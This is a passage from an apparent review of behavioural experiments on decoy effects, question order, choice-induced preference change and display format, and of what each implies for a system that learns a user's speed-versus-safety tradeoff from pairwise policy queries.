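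In a second experiment, Farmer and colleagues gave 143 students no time limit and set the gap in expected value as a percentage. For example, a 12% chance of 83 points has about the same expected value as a 24% chance of 42 points, and a 96% chance of 42 points is worth about 300% more. One group saw the gambles as grids of squares, and another read them as sentences. A third group picked the largest of three rectangles, whose side lengths matched the numbers in the gambles. The table gives effect sizes, meaning the average reversal rate divided by its standard deviation across people. An asterisk marks a value that differs significantly from zero.

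| Gap in value | Grids | Sentences | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60* | 0.76* | 0.24 |
| 20% | 0.66* | 0.48* | 0.41* |
| 100% | 0.47* | 0.40* | −0.21 |
| 300% | 0.40* | −0.07 | −0.84* |

(Farmer and colleagues print 0.91 for sentences at a gap of zero, but the t statistic beside it implies 0.76.)

Some of these results depend on Farmer and colleagues' decision to leave out people who often chose the decoy. Without that exclusion, the effects are not significant at 100% and 300% for grids, at 100% for sentences, or at the gap of 3 in the first experiment. The large negative value for rectangles mostly reflects inattention. People found the larger rectangle 98.6% of the time at that gap, and 31 of their 35 errors were choices of the decoy when the target was correct.

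The effect clearly fades as the gap widens, but this does not show that the bonus δ is larger near a tie, because the p(1 − p) factor is enough to produce the fall. With β = 1 and a constant δ of 0.4, the logistic model predicts a reversal rate of 20% at a tie and 4% when the options differ by 3 points of utility. Testing whether δ also shrinks would require converting the shares of choices back into utilities, and at wide gaps that estimate would depend on a handful of errors.

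Equal expected value is also only a rough measure of a tie. A cautious person may strongly prefer the safer of two gambles with the same expected value, but be undecided when the riskier one's expected value is 20% higher. Farmer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with differences in utility instead.

### Placing decoys at each person's own tie

Two later experiments first measured each person's point of indifference and then built the choices around it. In *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* (2022), Molter, Thomas and colleagues took four gambles with winning chances of 55%, 65%, 75% and 85% and adjusted their payoffs until each of 40 participants found them about equally attractive. Every test showed the two middle gambles with either a decoy or one of the outer gambles. Adding an outer gamble made the middle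 gamble next to it the compromise. Participants knew that one of their choices would be played for money.

When a decoy was present, people chose the target in 56% of the choices that went to either main gamble (95% interval 51% to 60%). At a tie with β = 1, that share corresponds to a bonus of about 0.24, below the 0.4 used in the earlier examples. If that bonus applied to Fast against Careful, the recorded weight would be wrong by 0.03. But people differed a great deal. Nine of the 40 chose the target more than 70% of the time, which implies a bonus of at least 0.85 and an error in the weight of at least 0.11.

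Compromises had less influence. The middle gamble received 53% of the choices between the two main gambles, with an interval of 49% to 57% that included an even split. When the 55% gamble was in the set, it received 37% of all choices, compared with 32% for the compromise and 31% for the remaining gamble. These shares are close to the equal thirds the logistic model predicts for three tied options. The compromise and similarity effects may have largely cancelled out.

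Spitmaan, Horno and colleagues (2019), in *Combinations of low-level and high-level neural processes account for distinct patterns*, used a different design with 108 people. For each person, they found the sum at which a 30% chance of winning it was as attractive as a 70% chance of $20. Someone who cared only about expected value would be indifferent at about $46.70. In the main task, people studied three gambles for six seconds. The program then removed one at random, and they had one second to choose between the other two.

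The removed gamble still influenced the choice. If it was worse than its neighbour, people tended to choose the neighbour more often, and if it was better, they chose the neighbour less often. In the pooled data, three of the four decoy positions had a significant effect, which did not weaken during the session. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a query loop in which the user remembers an option from an earlier question. But these people had seen the removed gamble a moment before, whereas a user answering queries would have seen it at least one question earlier.

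Spitmaan and colleagues then sorted participants into two groups by their pattern of responses. The group with the stronger and more consistent decoy effects also had higher indifference points, meaning its members wanted more extra money for taking a risk. Within each group, people with high and low indifference points responded to decoys about equally. These results have little bearing on whether ties make people easier to sway, because the procedure had already brought everyone close to a tie. The indifference point is most like the weight w in the car example, so the finding concerns whether users with some weights are more susceptible to decoys than users with others.

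Spitmaan and colleagues placed decoys equally often beside each gamble, so any effects on choice should have cancelled out. In the pooled data, people still chose the safer gamble more often than their indifference points implied. A learner that balanced its decoys this way could therefore still record people as more cautious than they are.

### What each explanation predicts near a tie

One of the oldest explanations is that a decoy changes how much people care about each attribute. The safety scores of Careful and Fast run from 4 to 8. Adding the decoy at (7, 3) stretches that range to 3–8, so Fast's 4-point disadvantage shrinks from the whole range to four fifths of it. If people judge differences relative to the range, the decoy cuts the weight on safety by a fifth, which is equivalent to a bonus of 0.4 for Fast for a user at w = 0.5. Users with weights between 0.44 and 0.5 switch from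 Careful to Fast. The bonus is no larger at a tie, but only users near a tie change their choice.

Simonson proposed instead that people look for a choice they can justify. Fast beats the decoy on both counts, which gives them a reason to pick it, but they have no comparable reason to pick Careful. Someone who already has a clear favourite does not need such a reason, so this explanation predicts a larger bonus near a tie. It also predicts no effect if both main options beat the decoy.

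Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, tested the two ideas against each other. In a Nottingham laboratory, 207 people chose between gambles, and each played one for money with real dice. The riskier gamble in each pair had an expected value about 20% higher, to offset people's caution about risk. In one problem, people chose between an 80% chance of £7 and a 55% chance of £12.50, and a decoy for the first gamble was a 75% chance of £6.

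Ordinary decoys had a small effect in Castillo's experiment. The share of people who switched in the direction of the decoy was about 7 percentage points higher than the share who switched the other way. In an earlier experiment by Kaisa Herne, which used gambles of equal expected value, the difference was about 24 points. The wider gap in expected value between Castillo's options may have contributed to the smaller effect, but Castillo also used higher stakes and a more concrete procedure, so the comparison can't isolate the role of a tie.

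Castillo then doubled the range that the decoys covered. The effect did not grow, although it should have if decoys worked by stretching ranges. The justification account predicts no effect when both main gambles beat the decoy, but in one order of presentation people's choices shifted 9 points in the opposite direction. People seemed to give more weight to an attribute when its range increased. Neither explanation covers all the results. People may differ in how they choose, since Castillo classed 100 of the 207 participants as consistent and found that 68 fitted the justification account.

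A third explanation starts from how hard the options are to compare. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that the ease of comparing A with B increases with the ratio

|u(A) − u(B)| / d(A, B)

where d adds up the differences on each objective, multiplied by their weights. The ratio is 1 when one option beats the other on everything and 0 at a tie. For a user at w = 0.5, it is 0 for Fast and Careful, 1 for Fast and the decoy, and 0.25 for Careful and the decoy. She can't rank the two main policies, but she can see that Fast is better than something. If she reasons from the comparisons she is sure of, she picks Fast. Shubatt and Yang prove that a decoy distorts choice in this way when the main options are hard enough to compare and the decoy is easier to compare with one of them.

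The same formula affects how much a learner gains from each question. The ratio is |2w − 1| both for Fast and Careful and for the moderate pair at (6.5, 5.5) and (5.5, 6.5), so the user's answers would be equally reliable for both pairs at any weight. The wide pair would then lose its sixteenfold information advantage under the logistic model. Shubatt and Yang tested the ratio in large sets of pairwise choices. People were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on the hardest comparisons than on the easiest. Their experiments cover pairwise choices and valuations, and they rely on earlier work for decoys.

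Howes and colleagues argue that following a decoy can be the best available strategy. They assume that people calculate the value of each option with some error, and that they also notice simple facts, such as which option is higher on each attribute. In the car example, these facts settle only that Fast is better than the decoy, which leaves three possible rankings:

- Fast, decoy, Careful
- Fast, Careful, decoy
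- Careful, Fast, decoy

Fast is above Careful in two of the three possible rankings, so if the rankings are equally likely, someone who knows nothing else should choose Fast. People who also have rough estimates of the values should lean toward Fast when the estimates are close and ignore the decoy when they are far apart. In simulations of choices between gambles, Howes and colleagues found that using both kinds of information gave better results than calculation alone. They also reproduced Wedell's reversals, which disappeared when they set the calculation error to zero.

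Their argument assumes that the options are drawn from a common pool, so that one option's position is evidence about the others. A learner that searches for informative queries does not draw options at random, so a decoy beside Fast may show only which region the learner has been searching. The simulated reversals also became much rarer when high values on one attribute almost always went with low values on the other, which is typical of policies on a Pareto front. Even when a reversal is a sensible choice, it can mislead the learner about w.

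Three of these accounts, all but the range-based one, predict that the bonus itself is larger near a tie. The data from Farmer and colleagues fit these accounts but also fit a constant bonus, so they don't settle the question that the selection formulas left open.

### The dispute over robustness

In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued that decoys work only when numbers describe the options. They found no effect when they showed people pictures of apples and oranges with a mouldy apple or a bruised orange as the decoy, or when they showed gambles as pie charts. They also repeated several older studies with picnickers as participants and failed to replicate the results. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn independently reported finding no effect with pictures and verbal descriptions, for example when people chose between Coca-Cola and Sprite with a lesser cola as the decoy.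 Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) review the dispute in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*.

Simonson defended the effect that year, as did Huber, Payne and Puto, who replied that it requires people to notice that the target beats the decoy and to have no strong preference beforehand. Someone who has always preferred Sprite has no reason to switch because a bad cola is on offer. This explains many of the failures, but it is also a concession that a decoy may do little in everyday choices, where people often know what they like. Consistent with this, Jennifer Trueblood and others have found the effect with unfamiliar materials such as rectangles, while Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2021) found none when people chose between films by title.

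Hasan and colleagues tried to settle some of the disagreement with a registered report, a study whose plan a journal accepts before the researchers collect the data. They recruited 2,293 people online, about 2,000 of whom chose from sets with a decoy. Some of the products were apartments, cars and laptops scored from 0 to 10 on two attributes. The two main options had similar totals, so a person who cared equally about both attributes would have found them nearly tied, as in the car example. They found a robust decoy effect across the conditions, though its strength varied with the order of the options and with whether the display used numbers or bars.

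The size of the effect depends heavily on the materials. In data Takao Noguchi and Neil Stewart published in 2014, the target received 82% of the choices between the two main options for paper towels and 64% for walking shoes. With β = 1, these shares correspond to bonuses of about 1.5 and 0.6. In a study by Andrea Cataldo and Andrew Cohen, which Hasan and colleagues also cite, the shares were only 50% and 55%.

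Sometimes the decoy drives people away from the target, which researchers call a repulsion effect. Yanjun Liu and Trueblood reported a weak one in 2023 when people chose between tasks that differed in difficulty and length, even though the task descriptions were numerical. Nathan Evans, Trueblood and colleagues reanalysed choices between rectangles and found repulsion in the two arrangements that put the competitor between the target and the decoy. They found strong attraction in three of the other four. They think people compare neighbouring options more, and that a decoy therefore helps the target only if people compare the two.

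Farmer and colleagues note that time pressure also reduces the effect, which may explain why it was smaller in their first experiment. According to Howes and colleagues, fuller descriptions of the attributes reduce it as well. Incentives have been tested less. Castillo notes that only one of 52 marketing experiments in a 2015 review used real incentives, but his own results and those of Molter and colleagues show that the effect can survive when money is at stake.

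A decoy effect remains possible in policy queries despite the failures with pictures and film titles, because those materials differ in important ways from a table of scores. The positive results do not guarantee one, however, and the repulsion found with tasks is a particular reason for doubt. Choosing between tasks by difficulty and length is about as close to choosing between policies as anything in this literature.

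### What a policy query has in common with these experiments

A query that shows policies as scores meets several of the conditions that favour a decoy effect. The user sees numbers for a few objectives, as in the studies by Castillo and by Hasan and colleagues. She has usually never seen the policies before, so she has no long-standing favourite. Late in a session, the learner also selects policies that she finds hard to choose between, much as Molter and colleagues did deliberately.

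Other conditions for a decoy effect are often missing. Many learners show only two policies at a time, and an accurate Pareto filter removes ordinary decoys. With five or six objectives instead of two, a user may not notice that one policy beats another on all of them. If the learner shows recordings of a car driving, the user has to judge speed and safety by eye, without the numbers that made the comparison easy in most of these experiments.

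Compromise options are harder to avoid than decoys, because a Pareto filter does not remove them. But when Molter and colleagues gave people nearly tied options, they found only weak evidence that being in the middle made an option more likely to be chosen. The effect may differ between cameras and gambles, and nobody seems to have checked whether policies are more like cameras or gambles.

A user's experience with the objectives could also matter. A dam operator who has balanced flood risk against power generation for twenty years may have a firm view of that tradeoff, even if every policy on the screen is new to her. Someone choosing a driving style for her first self-driving car probably has no such view. The experiments with unfamiliar gambles and invented products are a better guide to the car owner than to the dam operator.

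## Experiments on question order and repeated choice

Most decoy experiments analyse each choice separately, but a user in an adaptive session answers ten or twenty questions in a row. If one question affects the answer to the next, the effect could grow over the session or fade as the user works out what she wants.

### An arbitrary first answer

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay for each, knowing that either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless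 trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lesser one.

Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single price. Someone who might pay anything from $5 to $30 for an average bottle of wine has no firm answer when asked whether she would pay $25, but if she happens to say yes, she remembers it. She will then say yes to a better bottle at $25, and the prices she names later will fit both answers.

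The later experiments used an unpleasant noise, because it has no market price and people can hear it before they value it. Some of the 132 participants first said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths, nine times. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group. Both groups sensibly asked for more money for longer noises, and the gap between them did not narrow over the nine trials.

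Another experiment compared the effect of an early influence with that of a later one. Forty-four students heard three different noises and, after each one, said yes or no to hearing it again for a specified payment. The payments rose from 10 to 90 cents for one group and fell from 90 to 10 cents for the other. The table gives the average price, in cents, that each group then asked for.

| Payments mentioned | First noise | Second noise | Third noise |
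|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 50, then 90 | 33.5 | 43.5 | 45.3 |
| 90, then 50, then 10 | 72.8 | 63.2 | 63.1 |

By the third noise, the group that had started at 10 cents had just read a question about 90 cents, but it still asked for less than the group that had started higher. The first figure mattered more than the most recent one, even though the first had come with a different noise.

The yes-or-no answers also came to depend more on the amount offered. At the first noise, 55% accepted 10 cents and 73% accepted 90 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the third, the figures were 41% and 82%. In the logistic response model, β seems to have risen, so a learner would have good reason to trust the later answers more. But the experimenters had influenced the value those answers reflected.

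The last experiment makes it less likely that a learner could avoid these effects by asking only for choices instead of prices. The 59 participants first compared a drink of vinegar mixed with Gatorade to either one or three minutes of noise, then made a long series of choices between drinks of various sizes and noises of various lengths. Those who had started with the one-minute comparison put up with 82 seconds of noise on average to avoid the drink, and those who had started with three minutes put up with 162. Both groups accepted more noise to avoid a larger drink. Changing the opening comparison from one minute to three nearly doubled the rate at which participants traded noise against the drink, which is the kind of rate that w represents in the car example.

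Suppose a user has no settled view between w = 0.4 and w = 0.6, and the learner first asks her to choose between Fast and Careful, which tie at w = 0.5. If she picks Fast and then stays consistent with that answer, the learner will record a weight between 0.5 and 0.6. If a decoy or a chance remark had led her to pick Careful, the learner would have recorded a weight between 0.4 and 0.5 with the same confidence. The bonus δ affects only the question on which the display favours an option, but a remembered answer can affect questions on which the display is neutral.

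The influence may not extend far beyond questions about payment. Ariely and colleagues also asked participants to rank the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus, and to choose between the noise and having a finger squeezed in a vise. The earlier payment questions had no detectable effect on the ranking or the choice. In the vise test, 72% of one group and 64% of the other chose the noise, but the test involved only the 44 students, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

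### Earlier questions in surveys and shops

Economists often estimate the value of public goods with choice experiments, surveys in which people choose repeatedly between packages that differ in price and quality. Analysts usually assume that the answers don't depend on the order of the questions. Day, Bateman and colleagues (2012), in *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies*, tested this with a survey about tap water. They separated the effects of a question's position from the effects of what earlier questions had offered, and found robust evidence of order effects. Showing some respondents all the choices in advance changed these effects but did not remove them.

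If people pay less attention by the twentieth question, a survey designer can balance this position effect by randomizing the question order for each person, so that no one package always comes last. Effects of earlier content are harder to balance in an adaptive session, because earlier answers determine which questions come next. A user who leans toward speed will see a different series from one who leans toward safety, and each series may have its own effect. Day and Pinto Prades, in *Ordering anomalies in choice experiments*, found that the particular order of questions matters, not just their position, and that the effects compound over a series.

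According to *Learning how to choose*, answers tend to be more random at the start of a choice survey, so some researchers recommend opening with a practice question and leaving it out of the analysis. But the prices and other features in that question may influence the later answers. Even if a learner discarded the user's first answer, the first question could still affect the preferences it records.

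In *Order in Product Customization Decisions*, Levav, Heitmann and colleagues (2010) report three field experiments in which people designed custom-made suits or cars. They varied only the order of the features, as they explain in a 2008 conference abstract of the work. Some people started with the features that had the most options and ended with those that had the fewest, and others did the reverse. The order affected the design of the suits, and both the design and the price of the cars people bought, by changing how often people accepted the default option, which the firm had preselected.

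Levav and colleagues had predicted that people who began with the long lists would use up their mental energy and then accept defaults even on simple decisions. Their explanation was that self-control tires like a muscle. That idea has since lost support, most visibly in a 2016 replication led by Martin Hagger, in which more than twenty laboratories found almost no effect. The findings about suits and cars don't depend on it, since people may accept defaults because they are bored or in a hurry. Pairwise queries have no default unless the learner preselects its current best guess. A tired user who accepts that guess will appear to confirm it.

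### Whether choosing changes what people like

Order effects can arise because people remember their earlier answers and want to be consistent. A stronger claim is that choosing an option makes people like it more. The standard test is the free-choice design, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two of them, and then rate the set again. Typically the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Researchers call the combined change the spread. Brehm found a larger spread when the two items had similar initial ratings, as cognitive dissonance theory predicts. The theory holds that giving up something nearly as good is uncomfortable, and people reduce the discomfort by deciding it was worse.

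In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the free-choice design produces a spread between the ratings of chosen and rejected items even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imprecise, so people rarely like two items with the same rating equally. The choice reveals which one the person prefers, and the second ratings tend to reflect that preference.

A simple model shows how large the artefact can be. Suppose two items both have a rating of 6, and the person's true liking for each varies around that rating with a standard deviation σ of one point. She chooses the one she truly prefers. The expected difference between the better and the worse item is

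2σ/√π ≈ 1.13 points

so her second ratings will, on average, be 1.13 points further apart than the first, though nothing has changed. If the first ratings were 8 and 4, she would nearly always choose the item rated 8, and the expected spread would be only 0.02 points. Brehm's finding that hard choices produce larger changes than easy ones is therefore exactly what the artefact predicts.

Chen and Risen also ran a control condition in which people rated everything twice before choosing. The spread appeared there too, although a later choice cannot have changed an earlier rating. Researchers have since used such controls to subtract the artefact, or have avoided it by assigning people an item and making them believe they had chosen it. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined such studies in a 2021 meta-analysis and found a moderate effect that the artefact cannot explain. So choosing seems to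 change preferences, though by less than the older experiments implied.

It is less certain whether hard choices change preferences more than easy ones. The newer studies have concentrated on hard choices, where dissonance theory predicts an effect, so there is less evidence about easy ones. A learner with a precise estimate keeps asking about near ties, which are hard choices. If hard choices do change preferences more, the questions that reveal most about w are also the most likely to change it.

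### How long the effects last and how far they carry

The free-choice experiments measure how much people like particular items, but raising a user's opinion of Fast affects w only if it also raises her opinion of speed. Dan Simon and others showed in 2004 that something like this happens during a decision. As people moved toward one of two job offers, they came to think more highly of the features that favoured it and less highly of those that favoured the other.

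Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) then asked whether such shifts affect later decisions that involve the same attributes. They found that the shifts receded within minutes. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* contrasts this result with one from Tali Sharot and colleagues (2012), who found changes that lasted for years. The results may conflict because Simon and colleagues measured the value of attributes, while Sharot and colleagues measured ratings of holiday destinations. People may simply remember which destination they picked.

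If that explanation is right, asking the same question again some days later is a weaker test than it seems. A user who chose Fast may choose it again because she remembers doing so, even though her view of speed and safety has returned to what it was before the session. Asking about new policies that involve the same tradeoff would avoid this problem. Few studies have even repeated the original question later, since most experiments on decision making look only at immediate effects, as *The Synthesis of Preference* points out.

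In *Choice Construction Versus Preference Construction* (2008), On Amir and Jonathan Levav studied what people learn from repeated choices. Participants chose many times from sets with the same structure, such as a decoy beside one option, and then from sets with a different structure. Their choices became consistent, but the consistency did not carry over well to the new sets. Amir and Levav concluded that people had learned how to solve that kind of problem, but not how much each attribute was worth to them.

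In the car example, a user who repeatedly sees Fast next to a slower, less safe policy can learn to pick whichever option clearly beats another. A weight above 0.5 will fit her answers very well while these decoys keep appearing. When the learner removes them, she can no longer use this rule, and the recorded weight may predict her next choice badly. In a simple pair from the Pareto front, neither option clearly beats the other, so she at least has to consider the tradeoff.

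### Different paths to the same decision

The closest case in decision aiding is the even-swaps method, which John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa presented in 1998. It helps a person choose between options without asking her to weight their attributes. She changes one attribute of an option and states how much another attribute would have to change to make up for it. She repeats this to make the options equal on one attribute after another, so that she can ignore those attributes and drop any option that is now worse than another. If her answers were unbiased, the order of the swaps would make no difference.

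Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016), in *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method*, found that different sequences of swaps systematically led people to different final choices. They attribute this to biases that accumulate over successive swaps. One is scale compatibility, people's tendency to give extra weight to the attribute in which they state their answer. The other is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size.

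For example, a user at w = 0.5 is indifferent between Careful and Fast. Suppose she imagines raising the safety of Fast from 4 to 8 and says how much speed she would give up in return. Without bias she would say 4 points, which would make Fast identical to Careful. If she gives speed a third more weight because she is answering in speed, she will give up only 3 points, so Fast becomes (5, 8) and beats Careful. Suppose instead that she imagines cutting the speed of Fast to 4 and says how much extra safety would make up for it. If she now gives safety a third more weight because she is answering in safety, she will ask for only 3 points, so Fast becomes (4, 7) and loses to Careful.

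The table shows which policy each bias favours on the four possible paths.

| Swap | Measuring stick favours | Loss aversion favours |
|---|---|---|
| Make Fast safer, state the cut in speed | Fast | Fast |
| Make Fast slower, state the gain in safety | Careful | Fast |
| Make Careful faster, state the cut in safety | Careful | Careful |
| Make Careful less safe, state the gain in speed | Fast | Careful |

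In two of the rows the biases add up, and in the other two they work against each other. With more attributes, a decision takes several swaps, and an error can carry from one to the next. In a 2016 presentation on path dependence, Lahtinen and Hämäläinen describe a person who cares equally about three attributes but, in every comparison, doubles the weight of one of the two being compared. If she compares the first with the second and the second with the third, her answers imply weights of 4 : 2 : 1. If she also compares the third with the first, all three ratios come out as 2, which no set of weights can satisfy, and the best compromise is the correct 1 : 1 : 1.

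A learner that asks only for choices has no measuring stick, so that bias should matter less. Loss aversion can still enter if the user treats one policy as her reference point. In the winner-stays-on format that Zintgraf and colleagues tested, she may see each new policy as a set of gains and losses relative to her current favourite. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen cite 1990 research by Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius, who found that reference points matter for this reason when people search among solutions to a multi-objective optimisation problem. That makes their research more relevant to policy queries than the research on keyboards or noises.

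### Discovering a preference or settling on one

The economist Charles Plott offered a more favourable reading of such findings in 1996. Under his discovered-preference hypothesis, people have stable preferences but need practice to find out what they are. Their first choices are impulsive and easily influenced, but with experience, feedback and real consequences, their choices come to reflect these preferences. On this view, answers that become more consistent during a session suggest that the learner is getting closer to the person's true preferences.

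Coherent arbitrariness also predicts increasingly consistent answers, so consistency cannot show which account is right or that the preference existed before the session. A learner that checks whether its recorded weight predicts the user's last five answers will get a good result under either account. The accounts make different predictions about groups that chance has pushed in opposite directions. These groups should drift back together if practice uncovers a preference, but stay apart if people are only being consistent with their first answers.

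In the noise experiments, the prices given by participants who had been asked different starting questions stayed apart, even though participants heard the noises they had agreed to and received the money. Ariely and colleagues also ran auctions in which groups of six to eight students bid for the chance to be paid to listen. Bids moved closer together within each group, but the bids of groups that started with a 10-cent question did not converge with those of groups that started with a $1 question. A market can therefore lead people to agree on a value that still depends on an arbitrary starting question.

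Plott's defenders can reasonably reply that nine trials in 25 minutes are not much practice, and that few people have ever needed to know what a minute of unpleasant noise is worth to them. Preference reversals do disappear in some markets with repetition and harsh penalties. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) think most researchers hold a middle position, that people construct preferences in an unfamiliar area and develop stable ones as they gain experience. On this view, a dam operator might resist an odd first question that would influence a new car owner for the rest of the session.

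A query session also gives the user much less experience than Plott's hypothesis requires. She compares scores or short recordings and does not use the policy until the questions are over. Designers could test for convergence by randomly assigning half of their users to start with policies from the fast end of the front and half from the careful end. If the average recorded weights still differed after twenty questions, the starting point would be the only systematic explanation, even if each user had answered consistently.

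## Experiments on how options and policies are displayed

Two learners can query the user about the same policies in the same order but display them differently. One might list each policy's scores together, while the other puts all the speeds in one column and all the safety scores in the next. Either could show the scores as numbers, bars or a chart, change the unit or range of a scale, and present the policies singly or side by side. It could also replace the scores with recordings of sample trips. None of these choices changes what the policies do, so the logistic response model predicts the same answers in every case.

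### Scores grouped by policy or by objective

Cataldo and Cohen (2018), in *The comparison process as an account of variation in the attraction, compromise*, tested two layouts on 436 students, who chose among three apartments rated for size and location. The ratings were shown as horizontal bars, with one column per apartment in one layout and one column per attribute in the other. Bars in the same column are the easiest to compare, so a column per apartment encourages people to take in one apartment at a time, while a column per attribute encourages them to compare the apartments on one attribute at a time.

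Every student used both layouts. Two of the apartments had equal total ratings. The third was one of three kinds: a decoy, an extreme option that made one of the other two the compromise, or a near-copy of one of them. A near-copy should help the apartment it does not resemble. The table shows how many percentage points an apartment gained when the third option should have helped it rather than its rival.

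| Third option | Bars grouped by apartment | Bars grouped by attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | 0.9 | 10.3 |
| Extreme option | −1.6 | 4.7 |
| Near-copy | 4.0 | −3.9 |

All the values except 0.9 differ reliably from zero. When the bars were grouped by attribute, the apartment that beat the decoy received about 56% of the choices between the two main apartments. With β = 1, this share corresponds to a bonus δ of about 0.2, which would produce an error of 0.03 in w if the same bonus applied to Fast against Careful. When the bars were grouped by apartment, the bonus was close to zero.

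A plain table with a row for each policy and a column for each objective has the second layout, which produced decoy and compromise effects. Switching to the first layout, which groups information by policy, would not make a three-policy query neutral, because near-copies would then take choices from the policy they resemble. The first layout still has a small advantage for a learner that already filters out decoys, because it reverses the compromise effect and makes it smaller, while the near-copy effect is about equally large in both layouts.

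Students took longer to choose when the bars were grouped by attribute, so haste does not explain the larger decoy effect. Cataldo and Cohen also reanalysed eye movements that Noguchi and Stewart recorded in 2014. When people looked back and forth mostly within a single attribute, the compromise effect was larger and the similarity effect smaller, as in the table. The decoy effect hardly changed, so there is some doubt about why the layout affected it so strongly.

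### Charts with many inferior points

A learner with dozens of trained policies may show them all on a scatterplot, with one objective on each axis. *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic, 2017) first tested a simpler case, in which 305 people online chose between a cleaner gym and one with more varied machines. A third option, the decoy, was similar to one of these gyms but worse. When the scores appeared in a table, 63% chose the cleaner gym if the decoy resembled it, and 48% if the decoy resembled the other gym. With a scatterplot, the figures were 74% and 52%.

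The second experiment used scatterplots of about 20 lottery tickets, with the chance of winning on one axis and the prize on the other. Two tickets, each worth about $10 on average, beat all the rest. Ten to twenty decoys clustered near one of these two. Each of 73 people chose from 20 such charts and received small bonuses if their tickets won. When the decoys were near the ticket with the better chance of winning, people picked that ticket 82% of the time, compared with 67% when the decoys were near the other top ticket.

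With β = 1, those percentages correspond to a bonus of about 0.4 for the ticket near the decoys, the same value as in the earlier examples. However, Dimara and colleagues excluded the 27% of participants who always chose the best chance of winning. Including them would lower the average effect from 15 points to about 10.

A plot of policies could produce the same pattern by accident. If a learner trains more policies near its current estimate, it will also produce more inferior ones there. Plotting them all would surround the policy the learner already ranks highest with decoys, so the user's answers would tend to confirm the estimate.

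In *Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations*, Dimara, Bailly and colleagues (2019) tested two ways to reduce the decoy effect in the lottery charts. They first outlined the two best tickets in orange. The effect was 11 points without the outlines and 5 points with them, but the 95% interval for the reduction ran from −1 to 12. They also had people delete the tickets they did not want until one remained, which reduced the effect from 8 points to 1.3, with an interval of 2 to 11 for the reduction.

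The deletion group took an average of 14 minutes, compared with 6.5 minutes for the group that clicked on a ticket. Removing the decoys may not explain the benefit, since in 65% of the trials at least one decoy was still on the screen when the participant deleted one of the two best tickets. People may have chosen more carefully because the procedure was slow, or they may have decided first and then deleted the rest.

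The learner could avoid this work by hiding every policy that another one beats. Dimara and colleagues object that a system may not account for everything the user cares about. For example, the decoy at (7, 3) might give the smoothest ride.

### Numbers and pictures

Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, argue that decoys work when people can see an attribute as a larger or smaller amount. The failed replications with fruit and soft drinks had suggested that decoys work only when numbers describe the options. Viewers can see that one bottle is twice as big as another, for example, but the difference between a green bottle and a red one is not a difference in amount.

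In their first experiment, about 1,500 people looked at photographs of olive oil bottles and chose one to buy, knowing that bigger bottles cost more. The options were a big bottle, a small bottle and, in some cases, a decoy that was the same size and price as one of the other two but had less oil in it. Without a decoy, 42.5% chose the big bottle. A big decoy raised that share to 69.9%, and a small decoy lowered it to 19.9%.

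These effects are large. With β = 1, each corresponds to a bonus of about 1.1, which would make the recorded weight wrong by 0.14 if it applied to Fast against Careful. The effect persisted when Brendl and colleagues added price tags, moved the decoy to the side, or separated it from the bottle that was better than it. When the pictures differed in qualities such as colour, the effect reversed, and the decoy made people less likely to choose the option it resembled.

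Replacing scores with recordings may therefore fail to prevent decoy effects, because viewers can still see amounts, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car in front. Other features of driving, such as which lane a car tends to use, are more like colours. It may also be hard to see in a short recording that one policy beats another on both objectives, whereas this kind of advantage was obvious with the bottles.

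### One policy at a time or side by side

Some interfaces ask the user to rate a single policy or to accept or reject it. Christopher Hsee showed in 1998 that people's ranking of options can reverse when they judge them one at a time instead of together. One group said what they would pay for a dinnerware set with 24 intact pieces. Another group priced a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and some broken ones. On average, the first group offered about $33 for the small set and the second offered about $23 for the large one. People who saw both sets offered slightly more for the large set, about $32 compared with $30.

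Hsee's explanation is that people judging one option rely on attributes they can evaluate without a comparison. Anyone can tell that broken plates are bad, but few people know whether 31 pieces is a lot. In his earlier experiment, people who saw only one music dictionary were willing to pay more for one with 10,000 entries and an intact cover than for one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, but the preference reversed when people saw both. A 2023 replication by Andrew Vonasch and colleagues confirmed the effect for dinnerware sets judged alone. It found less support for the reversal, because people who saw both sets did not clearly prefer the larger one.

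For policies, the shift depends on which objective is harder to judge alone. Suppose a screen shows that Fast has a 20-minute commute and scores 4 on an unfamiliar safety index. The user will probably rely on the commute. Showing Careful beside it would let her compare their safety scores, which would move her answers toward safety.

Hsee points out that people usually live with one option at a time, so separate judgments may predict their experience better than side-by-side ones. Suppose two policies differ by 30 seconds on a 40-minute commute. A user who sees both on one screen will notice the difference and may give up some safety for it, but she would probably never notice it in the car.

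### Units, ranges and split objectives

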